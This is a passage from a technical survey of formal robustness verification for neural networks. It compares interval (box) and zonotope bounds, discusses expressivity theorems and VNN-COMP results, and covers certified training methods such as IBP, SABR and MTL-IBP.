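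A second hidden layer removes the limit. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, use a step that rises in a straight line from 0 at $x_0$ to $\beta$ at $x_1$ and is flat on both sides:

$$\phi(x) = \beta - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\beta - \frac{\beta}{x_1 - x_0}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - x_0)\Big).$$

The inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one everything above $\beta$, and the box bounds are exact on every interval. A network can classify any number of alternating points at a fixed radius below 1 by placing one step in each gap between neighbouring intervals. Each step is constant over every interval, so its output box has zero width and adding the steps loses no precision.

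The same steps bring the three-point task close to its limit. Let $\phi_s$ rise from 0 at $x = s$ to 2 at $x = 2 - s$. The network $1 - \phi_s(x) - \phi_s(-x)$ has score 1 on $[-s, s]$ and still crosses zero at −1 and 1. For $r$ between $s$ and 1, the box's lower bound on the score around 0 is $1 - 2\phi_s(r)$, which is positive when $r < (1+s)/2$. The outer points pass at every radius below 1.

| $s$ | Box proves every radius below | Slope of the step |
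| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 50 |

For any given radius below 1, some network with a steep enough step can therefore pass, but no single network passes for every such radius.

### Close approximation and exact bounds

This also explains how the impossibility theorem can coexist with an earlier, encouraging one. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved that box-provable networks can approximate any continuous function. Choose a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and a tolerance $\tau > 0$. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box of inputs in the region, if the function's true range is $[l, u]$, the computed range satisfies

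$$[l + \tau,\ u - \tau] \;\subseteq\; \text{computed range} \;\subseteq\; [l - \tau,\ u + \tau].$$

The ordinary approximation theorem for neural networks guarantees only that a network's outputs can be close to the target function's. That isn't enough here, because two networks that compute the same function can have different box bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev show two networks that compute the same downward ramp from 1 to 0. For inputs in [0, 1], the box bound on the output is [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

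Their construction cuts the function horizontally into slices of height $\tau/2$ and builds a separate network for each slice. Clipping confines each of these networks to its own slice, so imprecise bounds can cost at most the height of that slice, and only four slices can be imprecise for any given box. They illustrate this with $-x^3 + 3x$ in five slices, with a tolerance of 1.6. On [−1, 1] the true range is [−2, 2] and the computed one is [−2, 1.2]. (The computed range can be the narrower one because it has to contain the network's outputs, and the network only approximates the cubic.)

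Applying the theorem to $1 - |x|$ gives a network whose robustness on the three-point task can be proved with boxes at every radius below $1 - \tau$, where $\tau$ can be arbitrarily small but not zero.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev say their impossibility result explains the low accuracy of networks trained to be provably robust. One could reasonably object that the result doesn't support this explanation, because the theorem concerns radii right up to the point where intervals of different classes touch, whereas benchmarks fix one radius in advance.

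 At a fixed radius that leaves a gap between the classes, the approximation theorem guarantees that a box-provable network exists.

Having a robust network to start from doesn't make it easy to build one that boxes can prove robust. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the approximation theorem from ReLU to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid, but its construction, like the ReLU one, grows exponentially with the size of the input region. The paper also shows that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. If one could quickly turn any network into a close copy with accurate box bounds, a single fast box pass over the copy would estimate the original's output range. Estimating that range is harder than any NP-complete problem, even for a network with outputs between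 0 and 1 and an allowed error of just under 1/2. With an allowed error of 1/2 the task is trivial, since one can always answer 1/2.

Exact box bounds are possible for networks that calculate with floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) take any target function, rounded to such numbers, and construct a network whose box bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box in $[-1, 1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because there are only finitely many inputs. In the three-point task, this means there is a largest radius below 1, and a steep enough step works for every radius up to it. In 32-bit arithmetic that radius is $1 - 2^{-24}$, so the step would need a slope of more than eight million, even before allowing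 for rounding errors. The result shows that such networks exist but offers no practical way to train one.

### Which functions allow exact bounds

Over the real numbers, Baader, Müller and colleagues asked which functions have at least one ReLU network with exact bounds on every input box. They considered continuous functions made of finitely many straight pieces, since these are the functions that ReLU networks compute. Besides the box, they studied several tighter methods. The triangle method encloses each unstable ReLU in the smallest convex region containing its graph. DeepPoly keeps the triangle's upper side but only one line below the graph, here with a slope fixed at either 0 or 1. Multi-neuron methods enclose several neurons of a layer jointly. For functions of one input, the answers are:

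| Method | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Boxes can handle a rising function because a network can build the function by adding rising steps. On any interval, every step reaches its minimum at the left end and its maximum at the right end, so adding the steps' separate bounds loses no precision.

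Box analysis fails on convex functions such as $|x|$ for the reason behind the three-point theorem. The journal version of that work, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), describes the obstacle as non-invertibility, meaning that different inputs share an output. That is slightly too broad, since ReLU sends all negative numbers to 0 and the box is still exact for it. The trouble arises when a function takes the same value at two inputs but nowhere between them. A continuous function of one input does this exactly when it is not monotone.

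Baader, Müller and colleagues do not classify DeepZ, but the calculation for $|x|$ on [−1, 2] shows how it differs from DeepPoly. With a lower slope of 0 for both neurons, DeepPoly gets the exact range [0, 2]. DeepZ can't, because the upper and lower sides of its parallelogram must be parallel, so an accurate upper side forces the lower one to slope too. The triangle is exact for more networks than either. A convex function with ten bends has 1,024 simple one-layer networks, one for each choice of which way the ten ReLUs open, and the triangle's bounds are exact for all of them. DeepPoly at slope 0 is exact for only one network of the corresponding form.

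### The maximum of two inputs

With two inputs, even the triangle fails on a very simple function, $\max(x, y) = y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$. On the square where both inputs run from 0 to 1, the true range is [0, 1]. The difference $x - y$ ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper side of the triangle is $(x - y + 1)/2$, and the upper bound on the output is

$$y + \frac{x - y + 1}{2} = \frac{x + y + 1}{2}.$$

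At (1, 1) this equals 1.5. The neuron outputs 0 there, but a rule that uses only the range of $x - y$ must allow 0.5. DeepZ has the same upper bound for the neuron and also gives [0, 1.5], while the box gives [0, 2]. Yet the exact range is easy to find, because the maximum never decreases in either input and so only needs to be evaluated at two corners of the square.

Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network for this function does better on all squares. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is affine, so there is a small square on the diagonal $x = y$ in which every neuron is always on, always off, or switches exactly at the diagonal. Within that square, one can replace the network by an affine function plus a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ without loosening the triangle's bounds. Since this replacement must equal $\max(x, y)$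 on the square, it must be $y + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$, whose upper bound is too high by half the width of the square.

The triangle is the tightest convex region for a single neuron, so the result covers every method that encloses neurons one at a time in convex regions, including DeepZ. It rules out exact bounds, but close bounds are still possible because the approximation theorem also applies to the maximum.

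Bounding the neuron together with the other values in its layer solves the problem. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the smallest convex region containing all possible triples $(x - y, y, \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y))$. On the unit square this adds the constraint $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y) \le 1 - y$, and the upper bound on the output becomes exactly 1.

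They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function has a network for which the tightest layer-by-layer method of this kind is exact, and contrast this with the failure of single-neuron methods. But the two results have different requirements. The construction for the general result fixes one input region and clips the output to the true range on it, and the same clipping would make even the box exact on that region. The maximum is better evidence for an advantage, because a single network for it has exact bounds on every rectangle.

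Joint treatment is also not enough when the network is fixed. In one of Mao, Zhang and Vechev's examples, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through an affine layer and a ReLU, which can produce the hidden values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the hidden values. The true minimum of this output is 1, but any convex region containing the two reachable points also contains the midpoint, where the output is 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Enclosing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem unless the method covers the whole network. If it covers only a fixed fraction of the layers less than 1, it still fails on some network.

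## Image classifiers trained in the ordinary way: the measured difference

Each hand-made network so far isolates one effect. A trained image classifier has positive and negative weights in every layer and many unstable neurons, so the box and the zonotope both lose precision, and only measurement can show which loses more. On networks trained purely for accuracy, the box loses much more.

### Brightened digits and photographs

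Gehr and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2018, with their verifier AI2. They used two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. The largest fully connected network had nine layers of 200 neurons.

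The experiments allowed pixels only to brighten. For a bound $\delta$, every pixel with a value of at least $1 - \delta$ may rise to any value up to 1, and all darker pixels stay fixed. With $\delta = 0.2$, a pixel of 0.6 stays at 0.6, while pixels of 0.85 and 0.9 range over [0.85, 1] and [0.9, 1]. The allowed images form a box that is usually a small part of the ℓ∞ ball of radius $\delta$. Ten images per dataset and six values of $\delta$, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties for each network.

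On the nine-layer MNIST network, the box proved 11 of the 60 properties and the zonotope 43. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same shape, the box proved 25 and the zonotope 35.

The smallest bound, 0.001, probably allows no change to the image, so it doesn't test robustness. Both datasets store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If Gehr and colleagues divided these by 255, as is usual, the only pixels above 0.999 are those already at 1, which cannot increase. The region then contains only the original image, and both shapes are exact on a single point. Without the ten properties at this bound, the box proves 1 of 50 on MNIST and the zonotope proves 33. On CIFAR-10, the box proves 15 and the zonotope 25.

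The results for the convolutional networks were similar. On MNIST, box analysis proved none of the ten properties at bounds of 0.025 and above, while zonotope analysis proved eight at bounds of both 0.025 and 0.045. On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller, and at the two largest bounds both methods proved the same properties. This may be because some photographs have hardly any near-white pixels, so their regions stay small whatever the bound.

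At each of the four bounds from 0.025 upwards, AI2 completed more proofs on the nine-layer MNIST network with sets of up to 64 zonotopes than with a single zonotope. That implies a total of at least 47 proofs, but elsewhere the AI2 paper gives the total as 45. With either total, the improvement is small compared with the gain from replacing the box with a single zonotope.

A single zonotope took less than ten seconds per property on average on the fully connected MNIST networks, and sets of 64 zonotopes took at most a few minutes. AI2 needed up to a minute and a half on the convolutional MNIST network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 one, its largest, with about 53,000 neurons. Reluplex, the exact solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was much slower on large networks. With an hour per property, it proved 3 of 60 properties on a network with six layers of 200 neurons, where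 sets of 64 zonotopes proved 57. On the nine-layer network it proved none but found counterexamples to some, so some of the 17 properties that the zonotope left unproved are false.

This is thin evidence for an exact ratio between the two shapes. The tests used only ten images per dataset, and the six regions around each image are nested, so the 60 properties are far from 60 independent tests. The networks were small, and brightening leaves most of a typical digit's pixels fixed. The box was also handicapped at the last step, where AI2 applies a ReLU to the scores and, when it uses boxes, effectively compares their separate ranges, so it misses any gain from subtracting the scores before bounding them. The zonotope was handicapped by AI2's split-and-join rule at unstable neurons.

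### DeepZ and its largest network

Singh and colleagues replaced that rule with the DeepZ parallelogram later the same year. They tested full ℓ∞ balls around the first 100 test images of each dataset. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, at radii from 0.005 to 0.03, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and considerably more precise. The four-point example, where split-and-join succeeds and DeepZ fails, is therefore a poor guide to how the two methods compare on trained networks.

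DeepZ was as precise as Fast-Lin, a verifier that encloses each neuron between two linear functions of the inputs, and was up to 2.5 times faster. Their precision is the same because the two methods are equivalent, as Jovanović and colleagues note. Both enclose an unstable ReLU in the same parallelogram.

The best-known DeepZ results are for much larger networks:

| Dataset and network | Hidden neurons | Radius | Proved | Average time |
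| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST, Skip | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| CIFAR-10, ConvBig | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

Singh and colleagues trained all of these networks with a system based on DiffAI, which computes bounds on the outputs during training and adjusts the weights to improve those bounds, so none of them is an ordinary classifier. The 97% for ConvSuper shows that zonotopes can prove robustness for a network with 88,500 hidden neurons when it has been trained this way. It doesn't show how well they would work on a network of that size trained only for accuracy.

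Singh and colleagues tested ordinary training, but on smaller networks and mostly at smaller radii. For a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 3,010 hidden neurons, the radii stopped at 0.003. That is less than 1/255, the smallest step between two stored pixel values, so no other image that an ordinary 8-bit file could hold lies within the radius. Training against attacks did not make this network much easier to verify. The experiments did not include boxes, so they show how zonotope verifiers improved but add nothing to AI2's comparison of zonotopes with boxes.

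### One ordinary network, five kinds of bound

Jovanović and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by applying several methods to the same normally trained convolutional MNIST network over a range of radii. For each method, they plotted the share of inputs proved robust at each radius and measured the area under the curve.

This area is proportional to the average radius that the method can prove, because an image that the method can prove up to radius $r$ and no further adds to the curve only from 0 to $r$. The ratio of two areas is therefore the ratio of those averages.

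| Method | Area | Relative to the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box | 0.73 | 1 |
| Slope 0 at unstable neurons (hBox) | 1.76 | 2.4 |
| Box ranges inside, CROWN for the margin | 2.15 | 2.9 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 4.1 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 4.6 |

On average, then, DeepZ proved about four times the radius that the box did. (If the vertical axis is in per cent, which the size of the numbers suggests, the average radii are roughly 0.03 and 0.007.)

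hBox, which preserves the connection to the inputs only through stable neurons, achieves a little under half of DeepZ's gain over the box. The rest of the gain comes from DeepZ's sloped parallelograms, which preserve part of the connection through unstable neurons. The parallelograms also include negative values that a ReLU can never output, but on this network the precision lost that way was smaller than the precision gained by preserving the connection.

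CROWN gives the same bounds as DeepPoly. Both use DeepZ's upper line, but their lower line need not be parallel to it. The lower line has slope 0 if the neuron's range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. Dropping the parallel requirement adds another 12%. In the third row, boxes are used only to enclose the hidden neurons, and CROWN then bounds the margin. The result shows that box ranges can be useful even where a complete box proof would fail.

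These measurements come from one network and one dataset, and Jovanović and colleagues point out that the areas depend on the network and how it was trained. With some training, the box can even match or outperform the tighter methods.

### What verifiers use in 2026

VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, has run every year since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report eleven teams, 13 tools and 30 benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

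α,β-CROWN won in 2026, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It starts from CROWN's linear bounds and improves the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent. This search can find the slope of 0.25 that proves the margin $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/4 + 0.1$ positive on [−1, 1], which neither the box nor DeepZ could do.

If the bound is still too low, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It picks an unstable neuron and treats its "on" and "off" cases as separate problems. The neuron is affine in each case, so the bounds usually tighten. The program discards every case it can prove and splits the others again, until it has proved them all, found a counterexample or run out of time. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound many cases at once. A single pass no longer has to prove the whole property, so a bound that is quick to compute can be more useful than a slightly tighter one.

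Tools that use zonotopes still rank near the top. The runner-up, Vibecheck, combines them with linear bounds, exact solvers and branch and bound. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. PyRAT, developed at the French research institute CEA, came third and relies on several kinds of zonotope. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, came sixth. It pushes batches of zonotopes through the network on a GPU, splits both inputs and neurons, and repeatedly narrows the part of the input set that could still contain a counterexample.

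By default, PyRAT runs the box alongside its other shapes and intersects the resulting ranges, as *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* explains. PyRAT can also attach inequalities to a zonotope. For an unstable neuron with input $x$ and output $y$, it adds $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge x$, which cut the DeepZ parallelogram down to the triangle. These settle the margin that defeated DeepZ, because

$$y - \tfrac{1}{4}x = \tfrac{3}{4}\,y + \tfrac{1}{4}(y - x) \ge 0,$$

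so the margin is at least 0.1. PyRAT searches for the weights in such a combination (here 3/4 and 1/4) by gradient ascent. Any non-negative weights give a valid bound, so stopping the search early costs precision and never soundness.

Noise symbols also help PyRAT choose which neuron to split. Each unstable neuron adds its own symbol, and the size of that symbol's coefficient at the output shows how much of the final uncertainty comes from approximating that neuron, which a box does not record. PyRAT multiplies the coefficient by an estimate of how much fixing the neuron as on or off would change it.

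Agate was the only entry whose proofs relied on boxes alone, which it combined with input splitting. It finished last, but its rank is weak evidence about boxes because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid. The ranking as a whole is a poor measure of the shapes, since tools earn as many points for a counterexample as for a proof and none on benchmarks they skip. PyRAT entered all 30 benchmarks, while CORA entered only 19.

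Outside the competition, engineers use zonotope verifiers when a network has few inputs or when they need to compare two computations. Airbus used PyRAT on compressed networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The resulting system uses the network where PyRAT has validated it and the original look-up tables elsewhere. Debbas and colleagues bound the error that such compression introduces, also on collision-avoidance networks. Their method ran about 300 times faster with plain zonotopes than an earlier method based on polyhedra. Zonotopes with added inequalities gave error bounds 70 to 85% narrower than the polyhedral method at the two smallest radii, but the polyhedral method gave narrower bounds at larger radii.

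### Rounding errors

A proof about real numbers can fail for the program that runs. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because 16,777,217 has no exact representation. Subtracting 16,777,216 then leaves 0, whereas doing the subtraction first leaves 1. A neuron adds hundreds of products, and different hardware may add them in different orders, so the computed sums can differ.

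DeepZ handles this by storing a small interval in place of each number in an affine form:

$$[\alpha_0, \beta_0] + [\alpha_1, \beta_1]\,\varepsilon_1 + \dots + [\alpha_m, \beta_m]\,\varepsilon_m .$$

After every operation, DeepZ rounds the lower end of each range down and the upper end up, and it adds an allowance for the order of additions. The final range therefore covers the network's outputs when computed in floating-point arithmetic, under any rounding mode. Fast-Lin, which matched DeepZ's precision, does not account for these rounding errors.

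PyRAT also rounds outwards, so its ranges contain the exact real-number result. It can do this only on a CPU, because the rounding direction can't be changed on a GPU. Users therefore have to choose between the speed needed for large networks and protection against rounding errors.

Rounding also affects counterexamples. Until 2025, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated a property's constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly inside the allowed set. If the network's output meets the conditions for a counterexample only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the software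 that runs the network.

### How large the networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. There were only 18 problems for it, ranging from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. When few inputs vary, a zonotope starts with few noise symbols, however large the network is.

More typical image benchmarks used networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and allowed 100 seconds per image. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark among these and removed images that plain CROWN could already prove. But CROWN was also used to train those networks, so their training was no more ordinary than that of DeepZ's largest network. Another benchmark used two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, but these had only about 70,000 parameters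 each. The CORA team's benchmark included ordinarily trained classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons, about the size of AI2's largest fully connected network from 2018. It allowed an average of 30 seconds per problem.

Verification is even more limited for stronger properties and larger models. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* compares pairs of inputs across a whole input space instead of around one image. It handles networks up to 500 ReLUs wide, or six layers deep with 50 ReLUs per layer, whereas the previous best was 15 ReLUs. For language models, *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a verifier to GPT-2 one layer at a time, because current verifiers cannot propagate a set of inputs through the full model.

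Even on networks designed for proofs, the best verifier can fail to reach an answer. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six classifiers with recent certified training methods and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 ended without an answer. The rate was highest, at 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255.

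## Networks trained with box bounds: why the box becomes accurate

The box proves robustness for far fewer inputs than the zonotope on networks trained only for accuracy, but when training includes box bounds, the share it proves is often within a percentage point of an exact solver's. Such training finds weights for which the same box rules lose little precision.

Mirman and colleagues introduced this kind of training in 2018, in the paper that also contains the hybrid zonotope. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues showed that, with the right loss and training schedule, boxes alone could give the best results of the time. Their version is called interval bound propagation (IBP).

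### The training procedure

For each training image, with correct class $t$ and a current radius $\delta$, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the image through the network and records the ordinary scores.
2. It computes the box for the ball of radius $\delta$, layer by layer.
3. It forms the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for class $t$ and the upper bound for every other class.
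4. It computes a loss on both sets of scores and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers a weighted sum of the two.

The loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers. If $m_k$ is the margin over class $k$, it equals

$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne t} e^{-m_k}\Big),$$

which is close to 0 when every margin is large and grows steadily as a margin becomes negative. The weighted sum is

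$$L = \kappa\,\ell_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-\kappa)\,\ell_{\text{worst case}}.$$

Gowal and colleagues lower $\kappa$ from 1 to 1/2 and slowly raise $\delta$ from 0 to the target, which may be larger than the radius used for testing. They found in experiments that raising $\delta$ gradually was necessary. This is probably because a new network has extremely wide boxes. A network that gives all ten classes the same constant score has a worst-case loss of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ at any radius, so training at the full radius from the start could settle on a network that ignores its input.

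Training with box bounds takes little time. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for adversarial training, which runs an attack on each image and trains on the result.

To see how accurate the boxes had become, Gowal and colleagues also verified their trained networks with an exact solver. These are the certified accuracies (SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers):

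| Dataset and radius | Box | Exact solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 95.47% | 95.52% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 84.99% | 85.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 60.65% | 62.40% |

The solver had a time limit, and images it could not decide in time count as unproved, so the true gaps may be slightly larger. Even so, the solver proves many more images than the box bounds do only for the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255.

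### How the weights change

A small change to the two-layer classifier from earlier shows how training can make a box tighter. Let the second input have weight $a$ in place of 1:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + a x_2 + 3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - a x_2 + 3).$$

The margin is still $h_1 + h_2 - 3$. While both neurons are on, this equals $2x_1 + 3$, so the ordinary loss does not depend on $a$. But the box's lower bound is $3 - 2(1 + a)\delta$ for $a \ge 0$, which rises as $a$ falls. At $\delta = 1$ and $a = 1$, the bound is −1 and the worst-case loss is 1.31. Training lowers $a$ without changing the function the network computes on the ball. At $a = 0$, the loss is 0.31 and the bound is 1, which is exact and proves the network robust.

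Mao and colleagues measure tightness as the true half-width divided by the box's half-width. Here that ratio is $2/(2 + 2a)$, which rises from 0.5 to 1 as $a$ falls from 1 to 0.

The sign condition for an exact box is that no two paths from the same input to the same output have weights of opposite sign. The example meets this condition at $a = 0$, where both paths from $x_2$ have weight zero.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness in an infinitely small ball around each input, where no neuron switches on or off. This measure could be misleading for larger balls, so they compared it with exact values on a small MNIST network trained at a radius of 0.05. The average error was at most 0.5% up to that radius and 2.2% at twice that radius. The error stays small because only about 1% of neurons are unstable, meaning they can switch on or off within the ball, in the networks and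 at the radii that researchers usually study. This also helps the zonotope, which loses precision only at unstable neurons.

They also prove that, in linear networks whose weights meet certain conditions, a small training step that lowers the part of the loss caused by the radius never lowers tightness.

### Width, depth and training radius

Before training, the weights are random and tightness is low. For each input, an output of a two-layer linear network sums one path per hidden neuron. With $d$ hidden neurons, the signed sum, which determines the true range, grows like $\sqrt{d}$ because positive and negative paths partly cancel. The sum of absolute values, which determines the box's width, grows like $d$. Tightness is therefore roughly $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$, or 0.056 for 500 neurons. With six layers of that width, it is at most about 0.0002. Scaling the initial weights down doesn't help,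 since it shrinks the true range and the box by the same factor.

Narrow networks have a different problem in box training, because compressing the input can make the boxes grow. Mao and colleagues consider a linear network that compresses its input to $k$ numbers and then reconstructs it. If the data vary in only $k$ directions, the network can reconstruct every data point perfectly. Yet for a random choice of directions, the radius of the layer-by-layer box grows in proportion to $k$, and even that of the smallest enclosing box grows like $\sqrt{k}$. A layer as wide as the input avoids this growth because it can copy the input.

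In their experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, width also helped. They trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers and counted the training images they could prove robust using the box. The count peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which suggests that deeper networks need such strong restrictions on their weights that they fit the data less well. Widening a seven-layer network from half to 16 times its standard width kept raising the count by smaller and smaller amounts, while tightness slowly fell.

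The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy with IBP from 55.85% to 56.18%. At 8/255, certified accuracy with IBP fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues report an improvement in every setting.

The training radius has a much larger effect. When they trained a three-layer CIFAR-10 network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05, IBP raised tightness to up to 0.98, while adversarial training barely changed it. This fits the results of Gowal and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 network had a much larger gap between box and solver at 2/255 than at 8/255.

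### The price in ordinary accuracy

In the two-layer example, $x_2$ had no effect on the answer, so removing it lost no useful information. The margin does depend on $x_1$, but the weights of $x_1$ also widen the box, so reducing the worst-case loss tends to lower them too. Training therefore has to balance useful information against the width it adds.

The sign condition restricts the network further. If no weight is zero, all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so the path through any one hidden neuron determines it. That sign is the product of one sign belonging to the input and one belonging to the output, so for any two inputs and two outputs, an even number of the four connections are negative. Such a network cannot compute both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, which have one negative connection. A network with some zero weights could compute both by giving each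 output its own hidden neuron, but this takes more neurons. The condition is stricter for networks with more layers.

Mao and colleagues measured the cost on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network:

| Training | Radius | Tightness | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% |

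A tightness of 0.001 means the box is about a thousand times too wide. Raising tightness to 0.8 or more lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points at the smaller radius and 27 at the larger one. In the three-layer experiment, the restrictions lowered even certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005, because the network misclassified too many unchanged images. At radii of 0.01 and above, the gain in provable images was larger than this loss.

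IBP training also greatly reduces accuracy on harder datasets. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with 1.8 million hidden neurons on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network reached 51% accuracy with ordinary training and 16% with IBP. Using the box, they could prove 6% of the images robust at a radius of 1/255, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

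### Smaller boxes and mixed losses

Tight box bounds make robustness easy to prove, but a network can be robust without them. Several later methods therefore rely less on box bounds during training and use a stronger verifier afterwards.

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, propagate a box that covers only part of the ball. Their method, SABR, first runs an attack to find an input with a high loss. It then places a box of radius $\lambda\delta$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, inside the ball so that it contains this input. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, the ball's radius $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. If the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, SABR centres the box at 0.56, so it covers 0.52 to 0.60. With $\lambda = 1$ the method is IBP, and as $\lambda$ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training.

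A smaller box reduces the excess width by more than the factor $\lambda$. For example, a ReLU whose input is centred on −1 stays off when the input radius is 0.5, so its output has no width, but with a radius of 2 its output range is [0, 1]. Müller and colleagues found that trained networks have more neurons off than on. They prove that if the centres of the inputs to a ReLU layer lean towards negative values in this way, the average output radius grows faster than in proportion to the input radius.

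Other methods keep the full box but mix it with the result of an attack. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, both from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and MTL-IBP averages the losses:

$$\ell_{\text{MTL}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{box}}.$$

In the original two-layer example at $\delta = 1$, an attack can find the true smallest margin, 1, while the box gives −1. CC-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ and SABR with $\lambda = 0.1$ both train on a margin of 0.8. Their loss is 0.37, much closer to the attack's 0.31 than to the box's 1.31. MTL-IBP with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives a loss of 0.41.

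Any of these losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst input. The final certificates are still sound, because the verifier that runs after training covers the whole ball and doesn't depend on how the weights were found. Müller and colleagues verified their networks with MN-BaB, which combines multi-neuron bounds with branch and bound.

On Mao and colleagues' four-layer network at 2/255, SABR had a tightness of only 0.182, compared with 0.803 for IBP. Its ordinary accuracy was 75.6%, compared with IBP's 63.0%, and its certified accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 51.3%. IBP-R, which adds box bounds to adversarial training only as a weak penalty, reached a certified accuracy of 62.0% with a tightness of 0.033. At 8/255, however, SABR's tightness was 0.950, nearly that of IBP, and its certified accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than IBP's. Mao and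 colleagues found that tightness depends mainly on the size of the box used in training, $\lambda\delta$, rather than on $\delta$.

At small radii, then, these methods lose much of what makes IBP-trained networks easy to verify. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists the published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, certified accuracy was 51.35% with a fast, incomplete verifier and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

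### Certified accuracies in 2026

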